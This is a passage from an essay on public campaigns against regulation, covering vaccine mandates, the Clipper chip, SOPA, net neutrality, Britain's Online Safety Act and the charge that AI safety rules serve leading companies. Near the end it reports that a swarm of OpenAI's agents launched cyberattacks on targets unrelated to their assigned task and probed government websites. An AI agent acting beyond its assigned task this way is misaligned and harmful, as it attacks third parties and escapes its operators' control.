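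| Karaivanov and colleagues | Proof of vaccination for public places | First doses of the required vaccine | Rose sharply |
| Mills and Rüttenauer | Proof of vaccination for public places | Daily doses of the required vaccine | Rose in France and Italy, but not in Germany |

A man who dislikes the COVID-19 vaccine might get it so that he can go to restaurants, then refuse a flu vaccine out of spite. Karaivanov and colleagues would count him as a success, but Schmelz and Bowles would count him as an opponent because they deliberately asked whether people would be comfortable with vaccination, not whether they would obey the law. His refusal of the flu vaccine is the kind of harm that Betsch and Böhm found, and a count of COVID-19 doses would miss it.

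The policies also differed in that a certificate lets people refuse vaccination if they give up restaurants, which works well on those who have just put off an appointment, while a universal mandate is aimed at the people most strongly opposed. In *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, a study of eight countries, certificates were followed by more vaccinations everywhere. Outright mandates had mixed results, and vaccinations continued to decline in Austria. That decline is hard to interpret because Austria suspended its general mandate within weeks and had already vaccinated most willing people.

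Surveys about hypothetical mandates probably also overstate lasting anger, since Granulo and his colleagues found that opposition tends to peak before a rule takes effect. But the studies of certificates cover only weeks or months, so they can't rule out a loss of trust that shows up years later, when a government recommends a different vaccine. There is tentative evidence that American conservatives have extended their dislike of COVID-19 vaccines to older ones, including MMR, but nobody has shown how much of that is due to mandates rather than the rest of the pandemic.

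On balance, there is strong evidence that moderate pressure increases vaccine uptake, and weaker evidence that it does lasting damage to trust. This is partly because governments count injections every day but rarely track the same people's trust over several years.

### Taking sides with a party

American opinion on vaccines divides more neatly by party than it used to, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that Republicans and Democrats process information differently. Another is that voters follow their party's leaders.

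*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) tested these explanations in a survey experiment with American adults. Participants read information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or the misinformation followed by a correction from Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. Corrections weakened that belief only when they came from leaders of the reader's own party, and they worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

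This fits Druckman's finding that a frame works only when it comes from a source the audience trusts, and it suggests that neither party's voters are especially immune to evidence. An earlier experiment, in 2021, similarly found that unvaccinated Republicans reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher after seeing an endorsement from Republican leaders than after seeing one from Democrats. Neither experiment measured opinions of mandates, though, and someone can accept that a vaccine is safe and still object to being required to get it.

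Following leaders can't explain everything either, because Republican leaders' messages on vaccines were too inconsistent, as *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* notes in its study of changes between 2016 and 2020. Donald Trump linked childhood vaccines to autism before his first election, then told parents during the 2019 measles outbreak that children had to get their shots. Support for vaccine requirements had also long been declining. Jones and McDermott's *The Evolution and Polarization of Public Opinion on Vaccines* reviewed polls mostly from 2001 to 2021 and found that Americans' views of vaccines' usefulness, safety and compulsory use had mostly become less favourable. Reported vaccination did not follow the same trend, which also suggests that attitudes don't reliably predict behaviour.

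### Florida and the school mandates

In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end every vaccine mandate in the state, including those for schools. He likened the mandates to slavery and said that no government had the right to tell people what to put in their bodies. When CNN asked whether his department had projected the effect on disease, he said it didn't need to, because the issue was parents' rights. This is an unusually pure example of an anti-control frame. The argument rests on rights rather than on the number of measles cases, so no forecast of an outbreak could rebut it.

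Florida's health department could drop four of the school vaccine requirements, including the one for chickenpox, by changing its own rules, but only the legislature could end those for measles and polio, which were in state law. Parents could already claim a religious exemption by submitting a form, so determined objectors could avoid the mandates, much as they could in England after 1907. The parents most likely to change their behaviour if the mandates ended were the busy or indifferent ones whom Bond had wanted to keep under pressure.

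Nationally, 70% of people still favoured school vaccine mandates when Pew asked in 2023, down from 82% four years earlier. Parents' confidence in vaccines was weaker and more partisan by late 2025. In a Pew survey reported by The 19th (2025), 45% of Republican parents were highly confident that childhood vaccines work, compared with 71% of Democratic parents. Only 29% of Republican parents were highly confident in the safety testing, compared with 63% of Democratic parents.

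The gap on safety testing makes it harder to explain Republicans' views only by a growing concern for freedom. Some may have objected to the mandates because they already doubted the vaccines. But Schmelz and Bowles point out that people who oppose a vaccine may also come to believe that it doesn't work, to avoid an uncomfortable conflict between belief and behaviour. An argument about freedom that begins separately from the science might in time change what people believe about the science.

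### Bodies and companies

The comparison with AI fails because a vaccine mandate acts on each person's body, while most frontier AI rules bind only a few companies.

Vaccine mandates and AI oversight also depend on different people complying. Vaccination programmes need millions of people to turn up, which is why Schmelz and Bowles worry so much about losing the public's goodwill. A rule requiring audits of frontier models needs the cooperation of perhaps a dozen developers. Public resentment could persuade politicians to repeal the rule, but it wouldn't directly stop an auditor from working. Identity checks for chatbot users would be closer to vaccine certificates, because ordinary people would have to comply.

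A conscience clause would also be of little use for frontier AI. England could excuse a few determined families because each unvaccinated child added only a little to the danger. If a single developer could build a model capable of causing a catastrophe, excusing the company that objected most strongly might defeat the law's purpose. Lawmakers can more safely exempt small developers whose models are well below the frontier, as the July FRONTIER Act does.

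The Leicester prosecutions may be more relevant. Fines and jail sentences gave the anti-vaccination movement sympathetic victims, many of them working-class parents who couldn't afford to pay. A volunteer prosecuted for publishing a model's weights would likewise attract much more public sympathy than a company with billions in revenue, even one fined $10 million a day.

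## How the internet-freedom movement opposed regulation

In 1991 a programmer named Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, or scrambling it so that only the intended reader could read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. PGP soon spread abroad, and the federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years. It came close to prosecuting him but dropped the case in 1996 without explaining why. By then he was a hero to many programmers.

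His supporters belonged to a loose movement of engineers, civil liberties groups and technology companies that has resisted government control of the internet since the early 1990s. Like the smokers' groups and the anti-vaccination leagues, the movement warned that officials were taking power over people's private lives, but its technical claims have held up much better than theirs.

### The Clipper chip

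In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while still letting the police listen in. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) explain the design in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history of the dispute. The chip would use a strong encryption method that the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, had developed and kept secret. Each chip would have its own key, a number that could unscramble its calls. The government would split a copy of the key into halves held by two agencies, which would release them when the police had legal authority for a wiretap. Officials called this key escrow. Nobody would have to buy the chip, but the government planned to order so many that it would become the standard.

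Whitfield Diffie, who had co-invented a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, objected that key escrow would require people to trust the government with their keys, when the main advantage of his invention was that they didn't have to trust anyone else with them. Companies disliked that the chip was expensive and had only one supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government could read.

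Some opponents also suspected that a voluntary chip was the first step towards banning all other encryption. A classified FBI report from 1992, which Jarvis and Martin quote in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, had argued for a similar ban on encryption that the police couldn't decode in real time.

The government asked for comments on the plan and received 320, of which two were positive. More than 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against it, a large number for the time. In a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Few of them had used encryption, so most were presumably reacting to the idea of the government holding a key to their phones.

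Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw in the chip. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to find the right key. The receiving chip checked that the block looked valid, but the check was so weak that a computer could produce a convincing fake by trial and error. A caller could therefore use the NSA's strong encryption and lock out the police. The flaw showed that the chip might not deliver the wiretaps it was built to provide, though it didn't expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, the outcome privacy campaigners had feared most.

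Kehl and her co-authors, who worked for a group that campaigned for strong encryption, call this discovery the final blow to the Clipper chip. But the government went on pursuing key escrow until 1997, with private companies rather than federal agencies holding the keys. To find out why it gave up, Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people in early 2021 and interviewed 11, including former officials and leading critics. Most thought the main reason was the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers, and none named the flaw Blaze found as decisive. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said officials found it easier to hear the industry's case than the case for privacy. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, said "nobody looked too closely" at whether companies would really lose those sales.

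The interviews suggest that the message about freedom persuaded the public, while a message about exports persuaded the government. This evidence is imperfect because it relies on people's memories of a dispute 25 years earlier, and one former NSA official thought that court rulings and public anger about privacy had mattered most.

Later events supported the warning that weakening security for the authorities' benefit weakens it for everyone. American export rules had pushed companies to include deliberately weak encryption in products sold abroad. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging apps. In both cases a measure meant to help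 the American authorities also helped attackers, though neither measure was key escrow.

Baker pointed out to Jarvis and Martin that strong encryption protects criminals and terrorists as well as everybody else. Knowing that a back door would make phones less secure doesn't qualify engineers to say how many unsolved crimes the public should accept to avoid one.

### What SOPA and PIPA would have done

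Leahy opposed the movement in the next big fight, which was over online piracy. In September 2010 he and Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill against websites that distributed pirated films, music and goods. Senator Ron Wyden blocked it. Leahy introduced a revised version, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), in May 2011, and Wyden blocked it too. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) followed in the House of Representatives in October.

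American courts couldn't easily shut down a pirate site hosted in another country, so the bills targeted American companies that helped people reach the site or helped it make money. Courts could have ordered advertising networks and payment companies to stop dealing with the site. They could also have made internet providers tamper with the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as senate.gov into the numerical address of a computer. Anyone who typed the pirate site's name would then have seen a government notice or an error message.

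Five engineers who had helped to design, run or study that directory explained what was wrong with this idea in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011). Criminals could already forge answers from the directory to send people to the wrong computer, and engineers were introducing digital signatures so that browsers could recognise forgeries. A court-ordered redirection would lack the site owner's signature, so a browser that accepted it would have to accept forgeries too.

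Tampering with the directory also would not have stopped much piracy. The site would have stayed online, and users could have reached it by changing one setting to use a different directory, perhaps in another country. Some of those directories might have been dangerous, and internet providers would have found it harder to spot attacks on customers who had stopped using the provider's own directory. When American officials seized the domain name of one popular streaming site, the site moved to a Spanish domain and soon had about as many visitors as before.

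The engineers said they supported strong copyright enforcement. One of them stressed on CircleID (2011), a website for internet specialists, that all five owned copyrights and didn't believe that "content wants to be free". This probably made them more persuasive to politicians who wanted to stop piracy, for the same reason that the criminal in Walster's experiment was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts.

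Other opponents went further than the engineering justified. In *Cybersecurity in the Balance* (2011), published by the think tank Brookings, Allan Friedman wrote that the bills would add new security risks but would not "break the Internet". The charge of censorship was only partly fair. The bills targeted sites devoted to piracy rather than political opinions, but blocking a whole site could also block lawful material. Courts in Britain and many other countries have since ordered internet providers to block piracy sites, and the internet has kept working. Browsers have mostly not adopted the signature checks that the engineers were counting on, so the bills' conflict with those checks would probably have mattered less than the engineers expected.

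### From piracy to censorship

Supporters of the bills talked about jobs, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimated that piracy took $58 billion and more than 370,000 jobs from the economy each year. Opponents talked about censorship from the start. Techdirt, a technology news site, used the word in its headline on the day it first covered Leahy's 2010 bill. About a week later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published a protest letter from 87 engineers. Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, collected more than 300,000 signatures on a petition, and Patrick Ruffini, a Republican consultant, set up a campaign called Don't Censor the Net.

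The campaign stayed small until activists organised American Censorship Day on November 16, 2011, when websites "censored" their own pages and showed visitors how to contact Congress. On December 22 a user of the discussion site Reddit proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, which registers website names and supported SOPA. Customers began to leave, and the company dropped its support the next day. In early January Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed attack on the $58 billion figure.

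The White House turned against the bills' approach before the largest protest. *Obama Administration responds to We the People petitions on SOPA* (Phillips, 2012), published on January 14, contains its reply to two petitions, each with about 52,000 signatures (White House, 2012). Officials agreed that foreign piracy was a serious problem but said any law against it must not reduce freedom of expression or make the internet less secure.

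On January 18, Wikipedia replaced its English-language articles for 24 hours with a warning that Congress might "fatally damage the free and open Internet". More than 2,000 of its contributors took part in the decision. Reddit also shut down for the day, and Google put a link to a petition on its home page. According to the Benton Institute (2012), Wikipedia's parent organisation said that 162 million people saw its protest and more than 8 million Americans looked up how to contact their representatives. Google's petition received 7 million signatures according to the Benton Institute, and at least 4.5 million according to the Pew Research Center. Fight for the Future, one of the organisers, counted more than 115,000 participating websites. Most of these numbers come from companies and campaigners who wanted the protest to look big, but even the lowest are large.

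The news organisation ProPublica tracked what members of Congress said about the bills:

| Position | Before the blackout | Early the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | No such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

ProPublica found no member who came out in favour of the bills that day. Its count relied on public statements, many of them sent in by readers, and a member who was "leaning no" might still have voted for an amended bill. About three in five members hadn't taken a clear position. But leaders in both chambers postponed the bills indefinitely within two days, without waiting to find out how those members would vote.

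### How the campaign spread

Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) traced the campaign in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*. They began with online articles that named the bills, followed every link in them to find more, and repeated this until they found nothing new. This gave them 9,757 stories published between September 2010 and January 2012. They mapped the links between sites, usually a week or a month at a time, and measured each site's prominence by the number of links it received.

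Techdirt received the most links, with 337, followed by the EFF with 315. Reddit, Wikipedia and the technology site CNET each had around 280. *The New York Times* had only 78. For more than a year, a small group of specialists kept discussing the issue while most of the press ignored it. Interest then rose sharply, and about a third of all the stories appeared in the week of the blackout.

An obscure writer could reach a large audience during the campaign if a better-known site linked to their work. Benkler and colleagues call these sites an "attention backbone". Few sites linked directly to Sanchez's article about the $58 billion, for instance, but Techdirt and the EFF pointed their readers to it, and Reddit users then shared Techdirt's version. The same process spread technical criticism of the bills across political lines. A technology site, a conservative blog and a video game site each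 published or linked to a law review article called "Don't Break the Internet".

This suggests that the censorship frame spread alongside expert arguments for it. The specialists who first used the frame also explained the bills, so a reader drawn by the word "censorship" could find a paper on forged directory entries two clicks later.

Links are an imperfect measure of influence, though. Benkler and colleagues didn't measure how many people read each story, and they left out Facebook, Twitter and private email. They also couldn't see the strategy meetings and phone calls behind the protests. Benkler had argued for years that the internet gives ordinary citizens more influence over politics, so the results supported his theory. He and his co-authors acknowledge that the case they picked was especially favourable because the subject fascinated people who were good at using the internet. Google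 and other large companies also opposed the bills, so the public may have defeated the corporate lobbyists who supported the bills partly with help from these companies' lobbyists.

### When freedom meant more regulation

Much of the same movement wanted the government to regulate internet providers to protect net neutrality, the principle that a provider should treat all websites alike. Rules adopted in 2015 stopped providers from blocking or slowing websites and apps, or charging companies extra for faster delivery, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Supporters feared that a cable company could otherwise decide which websites people could use.

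The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, in an order called "Restoring Internet Freedom". Opponents of the rules saw the government as the threat to freedom, while supporters saw the cable companies that way, so someone who sincerely believed in a free internet could take either side, depending on whose power they thought was more dangerous.

The FCC received more than 22 million comments before the vote, a record. In 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) traces many of them to Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups that spent $4.2 million on a campaign to support repeal. The coalition hired companies to recruit real commenters with gift cards and other prizes, but the companies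 invented comments and signed them with real people's names without permission. They produced more than 8.5 million this way, nearly 40% of all comments the FCC received, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*.

James's office obtained internal documents showing that the campaign's organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, Fortune (2021) reported. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that the companies had ignored warning signs. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

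The investigators also found about 9.3 million fake comments in favour of the net neutrality rules. A 19-year-old student had generated most of them with software that invented names. The student acted alone, whereas an industry with money at stake paid for the campaign against the rules.

The fake comments probably didn't decide the vote, because the FCC's Republican majority already wanted repeal. University of Maryland researchers measured opinion more carefully at the time by polling Americans after showing them arguments from both sides. About four in five, including most Republicans, wanted to keep the rules. The FCC voted for repeal anyway. It restored the rules in 2024 under a Democratic majority, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

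### Age checks in Britain

The movement faced a harder case in Britain, where the Online Safety Act is largely about protecting children. Since July 25, 2025, websites with pornography have had to check that users are adults, for example by scanning faces or identity documents. Sites must also keep children away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

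More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, five times the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. MPs debated the petition in December 2025, but the government refused to repeal the law. Many people also avoided the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Proton, a VPN company, said that new British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% within hours of the rules taking effect. Ofcom later reported that daily use of VPN apps roughly doubled to about 1.4 million people in August, then fell to around 900,000 by November.

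Neither number measures how well the law protects children. A VPN user may be a teenager looking for pornography or an adult who doesn't want to upload a passport, and few published figures separate the two. The half a million people who signed the petition are less than 1% of the population.

Opponents called Britain's Online Safety Act censorship, and some early results supported them. BBC journalists found that X and Reddit had hidden posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from British users who hadn't proved their age. The Act didn't require this, but companies face heavy fines for showing children harmful content and no comparable penalty for hiding too much from adults, so they have good reason to be overcautious.

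Critics had also warned that age checks would create collections of identity documents for hackers to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from one of its contractors. Users had submitted many of these photos to dispute decisions about their age. This was the kind of leak that critics had predicted, although the British law can't account for all of it because the users were spread around the world.

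Despite these problems, YouGov and Ipsos each found in the summer of 2025 that roughly seven in ten Britons supported the checks. Far fewer thought the checks would work, and Ipsos found that many people were unwilling to share their identity documents. Parents may want the state to try something even if a determined teenager can get around it, much as people support laws against selling alcohol to children without expecting those laws to stop teenage drinking. Evidence that the checks are easy to avoid therefore helped opponents less than the engineers' similar evidence about SOPA had.

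Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, promised to repeal the Act. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, accused him of siding with predators. This was a powerful counter-frame, but it did not address concerns about privacy. Politicians then moved towards stricter rules. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to bar children under 16 from social media and to stop companies from offering VPNs to children. The following month the government said it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

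### Why two campaigns succeeded

Opponents of the Clipper chip and SOPA could point to something that people already used and might lose. On January 18, 2012, SOPA's opponents blacked out websites for a day to show the public what that loss would be like. The Online Safety Act also imposed a noticeable burden, but most Britons thought protecting children was worth some inconvenience, while the film studios that supported SOPA had no comparable public sympathy.

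Technical experts were also unusually united. A few defended the Clipper chip, notably the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, but most leading cryptographers who spoke publicly opposed it. Their objections were specific enough for others to check, and anybody with the equipment could reproduce the flaw Blaze found. Experts on AI disagree much more about frontier models, and some of the most respected think the danger is extreme. Opponents of AI oversight can't claim the same expert support on the main question, though narrower technical claims, such as some made in favor of open weights, may be just as strong.

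The winning coalitions included the left, the right and rich companies. The companies seem to have mattered a great deal in the fight against Clipper, where officials gave more weight to their warnings about exports than to arguments about rights. In 2017, net neutrality had broad public support and the backing of many technology companies. But other large companies opposed it, and three of the FCC's five members could repeal the rules regardless of public opinion.

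Having a specific bill to stop also helped. A bill can fail at many points in Congress, and Wyden held up two bills almost alone. Opponents of the Online Safety Act had to persuade a government to repeal a law already in force, which is much harder. Laurin's experiments suggest that people also fight a restriction more when they think they can still avoid it, and SOPA was still only a proposal on January 18.

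Four campaigns can't show which of these advantages mattered most, and reasons for a victory are easy to find afterwards. But the campaigns suggest which AI rules would be vulnerable to similar opposition. The audits in the FRONTIER Act would take away nothing that most people use, and some AI companies accept them. A bill that made people show identification before downloading an open model would be a much easier target, because users would feel the loss and programmers could explain how to get around it. Supporters of right-to-compute laws hope to make all such bills harder to pass, so that they don't have to fight each one separately.

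## The charge that AI safety rules serve the leading companies

Large internet companies helped defeat SOPA. In the AI debate, some of the biggest developers are asking for regulation, and critics find this suspicious. They argue that a company would ask the government to restrict its product only if the rules hurt its rivals more.

### How a safety rule can protect the companies it binds

Suppose an AI law costs every developer $20 million a year in auditors, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The larger company could lobby for the law out of genuine concern and still benefit, because the smaller one might have to close.

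Large developers can also influence what the law counts as dangerous. Only a few companies have trained frontier models, so officials have to ask them which abilities to test for and which precautions work. Each company will tend to recommend what it already does. A company that never publishes its weights may sincerely believe that open weights are the main hazard. If it advises officials accordingly, a developer that does publish its weights would struggle to pass the resulting test.

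A licensing requirement can keep companies out of a market as well as raise their costs. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, or major long-distance airline. Applicants had to show that the public needed another airline, and the existing airlines could argue that it didn't. After Congress opened the market in 1978, new airlines entered and fares fell.

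How well this argument fits AI depends on the bill. The draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026 applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The hypothetical $20 million compliance cost would be at most 4% of such a company's revenue. The July FRONTIER Act set its audit threshold at $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a company at that threshold, three years of compliance would cost about 6% of its AI spending, compared with 0.06% for a company that had spent $100 billion. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI is well funded, but it is also the kind of challenger that OpenAI has most reason to fear.

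The cost of complying with safety rules is uncertain. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, reports Alexander's estimate that the rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If compliance costs rose in proportion to training costs, they would burden large and small developers about equally. Costs that hardly vary with a developer's size, such as a legal team, put small developers at a disadvantage.

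The July FRONTIER Act would also license auditors rather than developers, so it couldn't close the market the way the aviation board did, though the licence in the MONITOR Act could.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers profited.

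The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this story to AI in 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he also had money at stake.

Yandle's story explains how a law can attract support from people with different motives, but it doesn't show whether the law is bad. Closing the bars on Sundays might both reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, therefore define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. A rule that helps OpenAI isn't capture if the public gains too, nor is a harmful rule that politicians thought up without any help from companies.

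The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and heard 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and innovation in three.

Most of these experts feared that companies would bring about weak rules, or none, rather than strict rules that kept competitors out. One cited efforts to soften the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for the strictest duties. The experts most often described companies as influencing policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems officials think about. Most didn't believe that American AI policy had already been captured. Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and they took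 place before most of the current laws and bills existed. But the broader definition exposes a weakness in Andreessen's use of Yandle's story, because under that definition a company can capture policy by defeating a useful safety rule as well as by writing a harmful one.

### From Andrew Ng to David Sacks

The accusation became common in 2023, after Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time, so strict rules on release would have hurt it. Wei and colleagues cite LeCun and Andreessen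 as corporate figures whose accusations seemed to serve their own interests.

California's SB 1047 tested this charge in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophes. Ng, Andreessen's firm and other opponents said it would stifle startups and open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, though they would presumably have welcomed a bill that favored them. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it.

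Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more personally involved in shaping SB 1047 than the public knew. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), covers a long post he published in December 2026. He wrote that he had drafted several alternative structures for the bill himself, written most of the letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. He had thought the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, since all of them hated it. His account supports the claim that an AI company helped write the rules, but not that the leading companies wanted them.

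In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply deals well with SB 53 but less well with the worry that a startup might one day have to follow fifty different state laws, each of which looked harmless by itself.

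### Two letters in one week

In July 2026 the industry published two open letters with seemingly opposite aims. The first, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. It called for wider use of models that institutions can download and modify, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3.

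Four days later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later more than 1,300. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

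The second letter was easy to accuse of serving the leading companies, since their own employees were asking for a way to slow everyone down. But it proposed no licence, threshold or penalty, so nobody could yet tell which companies would benefit. The interests behind the first letter are at least as clear, since Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models and can expect to sell more if thousands of institutions run their own models.

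Tim Scott, writing in the left-wing publication Truthout, thought both letters would leave corporate power intact and give the public no real say. In his view, open models would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life, while government-backed pacing could make a handful of frontier companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules.

Scott's argument improves on most versions of the charge by applying the same suspicion to Nvidia as to Anthropic. It is also partly a prediction, because *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools without saying who would control them. A public agency with its own experts could use them against the companies, so whether Scott is right about the letter depends on whether governments develop that expertise or rely on the industry for it.

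### A slowdown or a cartel?

The argument became more urgent in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. It gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their assigned task.

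Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.

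The legal difficulty is antitrust law, because customers usually get worse products at higher prices when competitors agree to produce less. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that the law must give way "so you can form a cartel". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four paying chatbot users soon filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down.

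Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read this as an admission that pacing serves the leading companies. It could equally describe why companies ordinarily coordinate, since one that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't.

How much a speed limit would help the leading company depends on how the limit is designed. For example, if the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, its rival's scores 90, and both improve by 10 points a month, the rival is one month behind. A rule that held both companies to 5 points a month would double the leader's head start, because the rival would need two months to reach 100. If the limit applied only to models above 100, the rival would still reach 100 after a month, and the leader would then be only 5 points ahead instead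 of 10. The second kind of limit is better for competition. It also fits the safety argument better, because Amodei says he fears the most capable models.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argued that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself even if Amodei's concern was genuine. This objection is stronger than calling the danger fake, because it holds even if the danger is real.

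The other companies' reactions are some evidence against a plot by the leader. Altman said on the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not make the same commitment. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave up more than Amodei had asked for, although it also had a reputation to repair after its agents broke into or probed government websites.

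President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" that month. In a post on September 19, he blamed Democrats rather than the AI companies for the growing concern about AI risks and data centres, and promised not to hinder the industry. Yet on September 29 he signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

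The accord is voluntary, so it can't keep a new competitor out of the market. If it is capture, it is the kind the experts in 2024 worried about, in which promises replace law. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in the same month. But the accord is hard to blame for that, since many Republicans already opposed such bills.

### What sincerity proves

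The most direct rebuttal to the charge of regulatory capture came in October, in Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He considered three motives critics had attributed to the companies: advertising their products as powerful, distracting the public from present harms, and getting the government to ban smaller competitors. He called all three claims clearly false and gave three reasons.

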